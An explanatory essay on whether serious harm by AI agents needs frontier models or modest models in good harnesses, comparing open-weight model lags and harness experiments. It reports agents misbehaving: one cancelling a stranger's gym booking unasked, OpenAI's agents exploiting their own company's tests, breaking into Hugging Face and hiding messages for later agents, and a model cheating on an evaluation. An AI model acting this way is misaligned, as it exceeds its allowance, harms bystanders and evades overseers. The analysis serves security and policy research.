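# Do harmful AI agents need frontier models, or is a modest model with good tools enough?

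## The question and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of trained network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, combined with software that lets it act over many steps. It can open web pages, run programs, send messages and sometimes spend money. People use agents to write code, answer customers and run errands. Agents have also broken into computer systems, sometimes on a criminal's orders and sometimes without anyone telling them to, and security researchers disagree about where that danger mainly comes from. The scaffolding claim is that an agent's tools, its money and the weakness of the restrictions on it matter more than the ability of its model, so a modest model is enough. The opposing capability claim is that serious harm without a human in charge still takes a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time. The answer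 affects a good deal of policy, because the companies that sell access to frontier models can refuse a customer, whereas anyone can download a modest open-weight model and run it at home.

### The fitness class

On 10 August 2026 the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on a man it named only as Andrew, who had asked his agent to book his gym classes. While booking them, the agent found that the gym's software would accept bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week. The agent cancelled the place of the stranger at the top of the list, which moved Andrew to third.

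The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account of the mechanism. The booking software checked that reservations and requests to join a waitlist came from the person they concerned, but did not check this for cancellations. When Andrew told the agent to put the stranger back, it could not, because the software correctly refused to let it join a waitlist on another person's behalf. The agent described this to Andrew as a "classic one-way security bug."

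The accounts differ on the order of events. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* both say Andrew asked to move up the list before the agent removed anyone. In The Next Web's version, the agent had already cancelled the stranger's place to test what the software would permit, and Andrew learned of it only when he asked about moving up. In both versions, Andrew never told the agent to remove anyone. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency responsible for cyber security, treated the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with what its user meant.

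### What the agent consisted of

Seven parts made the episode possible, and the same seven recur in much larger cases.

| Part | What it is | In the fitness-class case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces the text and the decisions | Anthropic's Claude |
| Harness | The software around the model: its instructions, its memory, the loop that carries out its choices | OpenClaw, an open-source program |
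| Tools | The means of acting on the world, such as a browser, a command line or email | Requests to the gym's booking software, messages over WhatsApp |
| Credentials | Logins and keys, with the permissions attached to them | Andrew's account with the gym |
| Money | Whatever pays for the model and for anything the agent buys | Andrew's own |
| Computing power | The machines that run the model and the harness | Anthropic's servers for Claude, the user's machine for OpenClaw |
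| Provider | A company that sells access to a model, a server or a payment service and can cut a customer off | Anthropic |

A model by itself answers one prompt and stops, and keeps no memory between calls, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models. It can request the use of a tool, but other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the result as a loop in which the model plans a step, the harness turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new text. The agent exposed the gym's missing check through a loop of this kind. It sent a cancellation for someone else's place, the software accepted it, and that acceptance went back to the model as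 input for the next step.

Engineers have not agreed on terms. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the loop only and "scaffold" for the tools and memory. The Hugging Face glossary also records a broader usage, "Agent = Model + Harness", in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader sense is convenient here because the dispute is about whether the model or what surrounds it matters more.

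OpenClaw shows why it is useful to separate the model from the harness. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes it as a program that runs permanently in the background on the user's machine, wakes at intervals, reads files, sends email, executes commands and operates the browser. It works with whichever model the user chooses. A researcher can therefore keep the harness fixed and change the model, or do the reverse, and see how the results change.

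Official advice already puts heavy weight on the model's surroundings. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom hold in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, divide the causes of losing control over an AI system into "intrinsic" factors, which are the system's capabilities and propensities, and "extrinsic" factors, which are where people deploy it, what means of action it has, and what they authorise it to do. They concentrate on the extrinsic factors because researchers understand the intrinsic ones poorly. That is a sensible basis for choosing what to regulate first, but it is not evidence about which factors cause more of the damage.

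### "Autonomous" and "harmful"

How autonomously an agent acted depends on how many of the decisions between the first instruction and the harm it made itself. Those decisions are which target to pick, which method to use, when to act and whether to carry on when a barrier appears. Andrew's agent acted autonomously when it cancelled the stranger's place without asking. Afterwards Andrew told it to report the flaw to the software's supplier, and it worked under supervision, drafting an email and holding it until he approved the text. The model and harness were the same in both cases.

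According to The Next Web, the security researcher Florian Roth objected that the story is misleading because Andrew asked for first place on the list when no legitimate feature could give it to him. That is a fair point about blame, at least if the request came first. It is a weaker objection to calling the act autonomous, since Andrew chose neither the method nor the victim. Axios reports the same division of labour across dozens of AI breaches, in which "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means".

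Autonomy in this sense doesn't require an agent to have started on its own. If a criminal points an agent at a thousand websites and leaves it running, the harm it does is still autonomous. Some writers are concerned only with a narrower case. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whose view appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) draws a similar line between agents that people release on purpose and agents that spread on their own initiative, and notes that the latter face additional barriers. A modest model could therefore be capable enough to do harm when someone releases it deliberately, even if it is very poor at escaping by itself.

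"Harmful" has to be at least as broad, because the routes to damage differ in who wants it.

- **Accident.** Nobody wants the harm. The fitness class belongs here, and so does an example from the six agencies: an agent with orders to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates, because updates force restarts.
- **Misuse.** The operator wants the harm. iTnews' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reported in October 2026 on break-ins at scores of sites, with online shops in Australia, Canada, the United States and Japan among the targets.
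- **An agent acting against its owner.** At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Axios reports, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had spent weeks exploiting the company's own testing systems before they broke into Hugging Face. They left messages for later agents, with credentials and methods of attack. Staff unknowingly wiped the messages while fixing an outage, and within two days the agents had found another channel. An outsider can also turn an agent on its owner. In one scenario from the six agencies, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent relies on, inherits the agent's excessive privileges and approves payments with them.

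These routes place different demands on the model. In an accident, the owner has already given the agent its credentials, and it needs only enough skill to stumble on a bad shortcut. In misuse, the operator can supply the money, the targets and a carefully built harness. An agent working against a competent owner gets no such help, and the people it works against can read its logs and switch it off.

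### The argument in five premises

The scaffolding claim rarely appears as a worked argument. Set out in full, it needs five premises:

1. A harness can supply what a modest model lacks, such as expert knowledge, memory and a plan.
2. The resulting system can complete long tasks end to end, with no human finishing any part.
3. Many targets are weak enough for it.
4. It can get the money and computing power it needs.
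5. Provider restrictions do not stop it.

If all five premises hold for some serious harm, a modest model in a good harness is enough to cause it. How much each premise matters depends on the harm. A thief with a bank account and a decent graphics card can supply the agent's money and computing power, and if the agent runs an open-weight model on that card, there is no model provider to refuse its requests. For an agent that has to survive without a sponsor, the same two premises are among the hardest to satisfy.

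Most of the people who argue for the scaffolding claim work in computer security. In *AI gone wild*, a post for the security company Gen, Corrons says outright that agents are no more intelligent than what came before. What is new is their independence, their connections to other services, the permissions people give them and that they never switch off. Fort defends the premise about the harness in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort's company, AISLE, gave small, cheap open-weight models the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Claude Mythos, its new limited-access model, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concludes that the advantage lies in the system that people build security expertise into, and AISLE sells such a system. Ziegler, of the security-testing company XBOW, told CyberScoop that on long tasks cheaper models, given more time, now overtake the big frontier model.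 Ziegler added that half a year earlier an open-source model on a long and complex task "would just get lost", so by this account the premise about end-to-end work had only just become true. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) bears on the last two premises, because it describes a worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had infected. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), holds that small open models already match frontier ones and will carry no guardrails.

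Under the capability claim, at least one of the premises is false for the harms that matter. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the first premise on the grounds that AISLE's small models had been told which code to look at, what flaw to look for and which class of bug it belonged to. If so, much of the skill came from whoever wrote the hints, and an agent working alone would need another source for it. The post also lists Schneier among the experts who quoted AISLE's result, so those on the scaffolding side are less independent than their number suggests. The evidence against end-to-end work by lesser models is a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, relayed in April by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), that Mythos was the first model to chain individual hacking tasks into a complete intrusion without help. *Personality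 self-replicators*, an essay on agents that spread by copying the few text files that define them, raises doubts about self-sufficiency. Such agents need not steal a model's parameters, but they depend more on outside resources, and the essay rates them an unlikely existential threat.

If one of its premises is false, the scaffolding argument fails for the harm in question, but that alone doesn't establish the capability claim. For example, a modest agent might fail because no payment company will open an account for it. A frontier model might be refused an account too, in which case the model's capability wasn't the obstacle. A failure supports the capability claim only if a better model would have avoided it.

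The fitness class example is weak evidence for either claim. The target was very weak, which fits the scaffolding claim. But the model was Claude, from one of the leading developers, and a single run with one model doesn't show what a smaller model would have done with the same missing check. The harm was also not serious. Stix and colleagues would class it as a "deviation", their lowest category, which covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. The episode is therefore compatible with the capability claim.

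### Necessary, sufficient, or more important

People on both sides slide between three different questions. Is a frontier model necessary for a given harm? Is a modest model sufficient for it? And which contributes more, the model or the harness? An invented example keeps them apart. Suppose researchers run four agents a hundred times each against the same target and count the successful break-ins:

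| | Bare harness | Good harness |
|---|---|---|
| Modest model | 0 | 30 |
| Frontier model | 20 | 90 |

A frontier model is not necessary, since the modest one gets in 30 times out of 100. Whether the modest model is enough depends on the job. That success rate is plenty for a thief who can try thousands of shops at almost no cost per attempt, but it gives poor odds against a single bank that locks everything down after the first failure.

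How much each part contributes to the 90-point gain in the table depends on which is improved first, because each adds more once the other is better. Starting from the weakest agent, improving the harness first adds 30 points, and improving the model then adds 60. In the reverse order, the model adds 20 and the harness 70. Reid and colleagues describe real agents similarly: assembling the software around a model is "necessary but not sufficient" for a competent agent, because performance also depends on the model's capability.

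Many models fall between modest and frontier, so some harms may require a model that is more capable than a modest one but still short of the frontier. The harness could also account for most of the difference between strong and weak agents even if every agent with a model below some minimum capability failed.

In much of the public debate, people are answering different questions. Fort's conclusion that the advantage lies in the system is about contribution. The five premises, if true, show sufficiency, which is weaker than the scaffolding claim that the surroundings "matter more". The finding that Mythos was the first model to complete an intrusion unaided bears on necessity, but it covers only the models that the institute had tested by April 2026, in the harness it gave them.

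## What counts as a frontier model and what counts as a modest one

"Frontier" can mean a rank among the models of a given date, or a fixed level of ability, such as whatever Claude Mythos Preview could do in April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests models, uses rank in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It defines a frontier model as one more capable than every earlier model from the same country, so a Chinese model can qualify while trailing American ones. Nathan Lambert uses a fixed level in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, published in his newsletter Interconnects. He describes waiting for an open-weight model that could do the work of Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the first to do so, 204 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

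"Frontier" can mean a level of ability or a rank among current models. Suppose a break-in requires the ability that Mythos Preview had. If "frontier" means that level, the break-in will always need a frontier model, however many people own one. If it means a rank, the break-in stops needing a frontier model once a lesser model catches up. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) from start to finish. Five months after Anthropic announced it, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at this. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but independent scores also put GLM-5.3 only a little below Mythos Preview. So building such exploits required the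 world's best model in April 2026, but by September people could do it with a model they had downloaded for free.

A model's rank relative to other models still matters when attackers face defenders who use better ones. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. A fixed level of attacking ability becomes less effective over time against organisations that install the repairs, but against those that never install them, only the absolute level of ability matters.

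### How far open-weight models lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones (those available only through their developer or a partner), researchers take an open-weight model, find the earliest closed model with the same score, and count the time between them. Three recent measurements range from three to seven months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, a month after its release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. The tasks range from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at every level of difficulty. AISI also ran it on simulated networks, where a model has to carry an attack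 through many steps. On the network AISI describes in most detail, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These two comparisons give a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The research group Epoch AI combines many cybersecurity benchmarks into one score. Barry and Lee found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (both April). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

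General benchmarks show the shortest lag between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

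The estimates differ partly because they stop counting at different points. Raschka's gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and grew to 93 because another 29 days passed. Epoch also counts back from October, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, as Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) note in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Counting back from the release date would cut Epoch's figure by roughly two months and bring it close to the lower end of AISI's range, since AISI counts from one release to the other.

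The rest of the difference comes from what the tests measure. For example, several people have dated GLM-5.2's capabilities using different tests.

| Yardstick for GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index of mostly public benchmarks, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
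| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| All benchmarks together, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks, AISI | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| Work as a coding agent, Interconnects | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6.8 months |

The two rows from CAISI need some explanation, since no test was common to every model. The office borrowed a method from exam-setting. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

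p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The office finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit the known results. For the overall scale, those results came from 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On the published charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so an even chance becomes ten in eleven. Each model gets one θ for all subjects, which hides differences in its ability between subjects. GLM-5.2 is better at hacking than at most other things, so a fit for cyber alone makes it look two months more recent.

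GLM-5.2's lag doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, and the longest lags are on long tasks with many steps. Those lags are more relevant to an agent that has to act alone, but they are also the least certain. Lambert's figure is a personal judgement, and AISI regards its simulated networks as weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep to a plan. *Import AI 452*, Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a study that measured ability by how long a hacking task takes a human expert. The study put GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, 5.7 months behind, which is within the table's range.

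These figures all give the age of the closed models that open ones now match, but nobody can yet say when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2. The trend doesn't help, because the measurements conflict. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while the AISI figures shrank over much the same period. Dborin, of the company Doubleword, predicted an exact date in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, the same day on which Raschka counted 93.

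The latest test suggests that the gap between open and closed models has stayed about the same. In December 2026, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as a closed model from June, five months before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. Neither model completed the hardest network.

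### Downloadable and modest are different things

None of these open-weight models is small. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer has to hold all of them in memory to run the model at a usable speed. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers often use two bytes per parameter, and compression can reduce that to one byte or half a byte, though it may lower the model's quality.

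GLM-5, the model that GLM-5.2 builds on, has 744 billion parameters, according to the website Brain Drip. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, it needs 744 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. An RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran the one-byte version on rented data-centre GPUs, after checking that the compression did not noticeably lower its scores. The H200, one of the types it used, has 141 gigabytes, so it would take six of them just to hold a model of that size.

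Kimi K3.1 Pro is much bigger, with 3 trillion parameters, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. It uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word), according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces calculation but not memory use, because the next token may need a different part of the model.

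The table below compares the main kinds of model on one scale. The ability column lists the closed model that each one matches on general benchmarks. These matches come from Raschka for Kimi, CAISI for GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI for the rest. The hardware column gives the bare minimum, because its figures are based on the strongest common compression, half a byte per parameter, and leave out the extra memory that long tasks need.

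| Model | Ability | Parameters | Memory | Smallest hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | The frontier in December 2026 | Not public | Not public | No download, so access depends on a provider |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | Eleven H200s |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 744 billion | 372 GB | Three H200s |
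| Qwen3-235B, from Alibaba (July 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 235 billion | 118 GB | One H200 |
| gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI (August 2025) | Just below OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) | About 120 billion | 60 GB | One H200 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, from Alibaba (February 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 35 billion | 18 GB | One gaming card |

Only the last of these would run on a good home computer. It is also the only one that would count as small in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, where "small" means up to 40 billion parameters and "large" means more than 150 billion.

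Size affects who can stop an agent. Most people who want to use GLM-5.2 will rent the hardware or pay a company that already runs the model. Lambert used it through the hosting company Fireworks. A host can cut off a customer, but the customer can move to another host. A rich criminal group or a government can buy the servers and then needs no provider, like someone running a small model at home.

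An attack that succeeds with GLM-5.3 is good evidence that a model a few months behind the frontier can do the job with nobody in a position to refuse, but it is poor evidence that a modest model is enough. Public debate often confuses these two claims because both kinds of model are "open".

A given level of ability also becomes cheaper before small models reach it. One full-length run on the simulated networks cost AISI about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large Chinese open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model was weaker on those networks but matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year.

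### One level of ability, from March 2025 to February 2026

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how a given level of ability becomes available to more people. When it came out in March 2025, it was the best model on Epoch AI's general index, and people could use it only through Google. Epoch now gives it 144.6 points.

On 25 July 2025, just under four months later, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3-235B, which Epoch AI scores at 145.8. After that, Google could no longer deny anyone that level of ability by cutting off access to its own model, though running Qwen3-235B still required a data-centre GPU or several gaming cards.

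Qwen 3.5 35B came out on 25 February 2026, scoring 144.9 points at less than a sixth of the size. With compression, it fits on one gaming graphics card, so a desktop computer could now run a model about as capable as the best in the world eleven months earlier.

By then the frontier had moved on to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier and which scored 156.6. The gap of nearly 12 points is about ten months of progress, since the best score has risen by 14 points a year. The model running on a home computer was therefore a frontier model on the level reading, but about ten months out of date on the rank reading.

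Epoch's uncertainty range for the small Qwen model's score is 141 to 151, so the model may have scored several points below the original Gemini. Epoch also tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and compressing the model to fit on a gaming card may weaken it. But the result agrees with a broader comparison from August 2025, in which Epoch found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

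In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecast that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out. He calls this forecast conservative. In the Gemini example, the equivalent step from a large open-weight model to one that fits on a gaming card took seven months.

### Do equal scores mean equal ability?

Many users think open models are worse than their benchmark scores suggest. In a passage quoted in *My bets on open models mid 2026*, Lambert, who is enthusiastic about GLM-5.2, says closed models "tend to be more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores. The usual explanation is that developers with less money train towards the well-known benchmarks, either on purpose or because the test questions have leaked into their training data.

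If that is right, open models should do worse on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, checked this with 17 benchmarks. They set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five points, and recorded when the first closed model and the first open model passed each one. Open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

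The post acknowledges weaknesses in this comparison. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them poorly. Some "private" tests have also been less private for closed developers. OpenAI, for example, had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Both problems would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is. The post also suggests that the gap on real work is even larger, but describes this as speculation.

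CAISI's results show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's own private test, which involves rewriting a program in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The gap is wider on the private test partly because the public test is easier, which leaves strong models little room to pull ahead. But that can't easily explain the whole difference, because CAISI also found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on the private test, although the two models are equal on cyber tasks.

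There is less evidence from actual work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch's staff gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs, the closed models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with that. Cheating can also make scores misleading. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 cheating to reach correct answers in one of its evaluations.

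The objection is weaker for hacking. Moonshot is very unlikely to have trained Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new networks, and the lag there was still about five months. In tests by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its July estimate of a four- to seven-month lag may be slightly too long.

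The objection is strongest for small models, which are the subject of the scaffolding claim. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so their lag in real use may be longer than 6 to 12 months. Large models fell about four months further behind when the questions were secret. If the same is true of small models, the Qwen model that could run on a gaming card in February 2026 was closer to fifteen months behind than eleven.

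## Measuring how much the harness adds and how much the model adds

Premise 1 of the scaffolding argument is that a good harness can make up for a small model being a year or more behind the frontier, so the model could still do serious harm. A single demonstration can't test this premise. If a small model in an elaborate harness breaks into a server, we still don't know whether it would have succeeded without the harness, or how much better a frontier model would have done in the same harness.

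### Four agents instead of one

Researchers can measure how much the harness and the model each add by running the four agents from the invented break-in example: a modest and a frontier model, each in a bare or "thin" harness and in a "rich" one with instructions, memory and checks. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat this two-by-two grid as the smallest valid design. Everything else must stay constant, including the order of the tasks, the machines, the scoring program, the model's settings and the rule for ending a run.

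Three numbers summarise the four scores. The harness effect is the average gain from the richer harness across the two models. The model effect is the average gain from the frontier model across the two harnesses. The interaction is the frontier model's gain from the richer harness minus the modest model's gain. The numbers in this table are invented, and each score is a percentage of tasks completed.

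| Pattern | Modest, thin | Modest, rich | Frontier, thin | Frontier, rich | Harness effect | Model effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gains | 20 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Catching up | 20 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 35 | 25 | −30 |
| Pulling away | 5 | 15 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 45 | +40 |

In the catching-up pattern, the rich harness adds 50 points to the modest model and 20 to the frontier model. The average gain is 35 points and the interaction is 20 − 50 = −30. The frontier model's lead shrinks from 40 points to 10, so the harness has supplied most of what the modest model lacked, as premise 1 predicts.

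With separate gains, the modest model in the rich harness beats the bare frontier model by 50 to 40. But the frontier model still leads by 20 points when both have the same harness, so the harness does not make up for what the modest model lacks. In the pulling-away pattern, mainly the stronger model can use the harness, and premise 1 is false for that task.

The harness effect is nearly the same in all three patterns, so a study that reports only that the effect is large doesn't settle premise 1.

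Percentage points can also mislead near the top of the scale. Suppose a harness takes a modest model from 10% to 30% and a frontier model from 80% to 95%. The modest model gains more points (20 against 15), but its odds of success rise by a factor of 3.9, compared with 4.75 for the frontier model. Most studies report points, which can make a harness look useless for a frontier model that has few points left to gain.

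### Tasks on which weak models caught up

The clearest case of catching up is an experiment in which AI models wrote the harnesses. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,900 questions about what the characters in a story believe or want. Another model, usually a stronger one, received 5% of the questions with their answers. It wrote a harness, tested it, looked at the mistakes and revised it.

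Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 out of 1. It averaged 0.763 across 57 of these automatically built harnesses and reached 0.912 in the best run. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a harness, so on these questions, adding a typical harness to GPT-5.4-mini raised the score about twice as much as switching to the larger model.

Five of the builders also wrote harnesses for Gemini-3.5-flash, the stronger model. With harnesses, the weaker model's score rose from 0.488 to 0.750 and Gemini-3.5-flash's rose from 0.761 to 0.871, which cut the stronger model's lead from 27 points to 12.

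Much of the gain came from answering questions with ordinary code instead of the model. The builders found that this worked because many of the questions have a regular structure. Harnesses that answered more questions in code tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72). In one run, code written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered nearly all the questions and scored 0.879, so that score mostly reflects a conventional program rather than the modest model attached to it.

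The model's weakness remained where nobody could reduce the task to code. Qian and colleagues pooled the eight strongest harnesses and found almost perfect accuracy on questions that didn't require tracking beliefs, but only 70% on questions with four layers of belief, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks Dan thinks. On this evidence, premise 1 holds for the parts of a job that somebody can turn into rules beforehand.

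The harness effect is even larger in office work. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, built imitations of Slack and four Google services, then ran six models on them in OpenClaw, the harness from the fitness-class case. On ordinary tasks, the models succeeded 0% to 8% of the time. When the researchers added files explaining how to operate each service and a prompt with ten rules for working safely and thoroughly, success rose to between 39% and 63%. The top five models finished within 10 points of each other, with no statistically significant differences among them.

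The bare agents failed mostly because they didn't know the commands. Agents without the instruction files produced over a thousand errors by inventing commands, and 39% to 65% of the bare runs ended within three steps. Li, Choe and colleagues refined their additions on the same tasks they tested on, so they regard the gain as an upper bound for new tasks.

The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored zero without the additions and reached 39% and 63% with them. For this pair, the harness effect is 51 points and the model effect is 12. The interaction is +24 because the additions raised Opus's score 24 points more than Flash-Lite's. A harness can therefore have a much larger effect than the model and still widen the gap between a weak model and a strong one.

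ClawsBench also included 24 tasks that tested whether agents would do harm, such as leaking confidential files or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Bare agents took unsafe actions in 0% to 4% of runs, largely because they could hardly act at all. With the additions, the rate was between 7% and 23%, and it did not follow capability. Opus 4.6 and Flash-Lite both had a rate of 23%, though they were at opposite ends of the ranking for success. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, partly because it refused many tasks. These results give no sign that choosing a better model protects an owner from accidents, but rates in normal use could be quite different because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke violations.

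*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models small enough that they would certainly run on an old home computer, which neither of the earlier experiments did. Wang and Huang ran four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses, on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The 18 tasks included cleaning data and writing up a set of records, and a program scored the files each agent left.

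Mingbird, a harness that Wang and Huang wrote for small models, had the highest average score at every model size. In pi, a minimal harness with four tools, the smallest model scored 0.172 and the largest 0.893. In Mingbird they scored 0.664 and 0.968, so the largest model's lead fell from 0.72 to 0.30. The smallest model scored higher in Mingbird than the largest model did in two of the other harnesses.

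The failures that separated good harnesses from bad ones were ordinary. In 127 of 357 runs the agent produced none of the required files, and in 85 of those the program ended normally, as if the work were done. Removing one rule that stops the model from repeating itself lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411. Mingbird was built around its checks on finished work, but they made no clear difference to the average score.

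This is good evidence that a small model can be much more useful than it looks in the wrong harness, but weaker evidence that the harness makes up for a model's small size. The winning harness belongs to the people who ran the test. The smallest model's score in it fell from 0.664 to 0.503 and then 0.431 when they repeated the same setup, and the largest model was already close to a perfect score. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell whether the harness matters more or less as models grow.

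### Tasks on which the model sets the limit

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often affects performance more than the model does. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. But they chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, so a large model effect was unlikely, and they limit their thesis to frontier models of comparable ability. The result is a reason to choose a harness carefully, but it has little bearing on whether a modest model can replace a frontier one.

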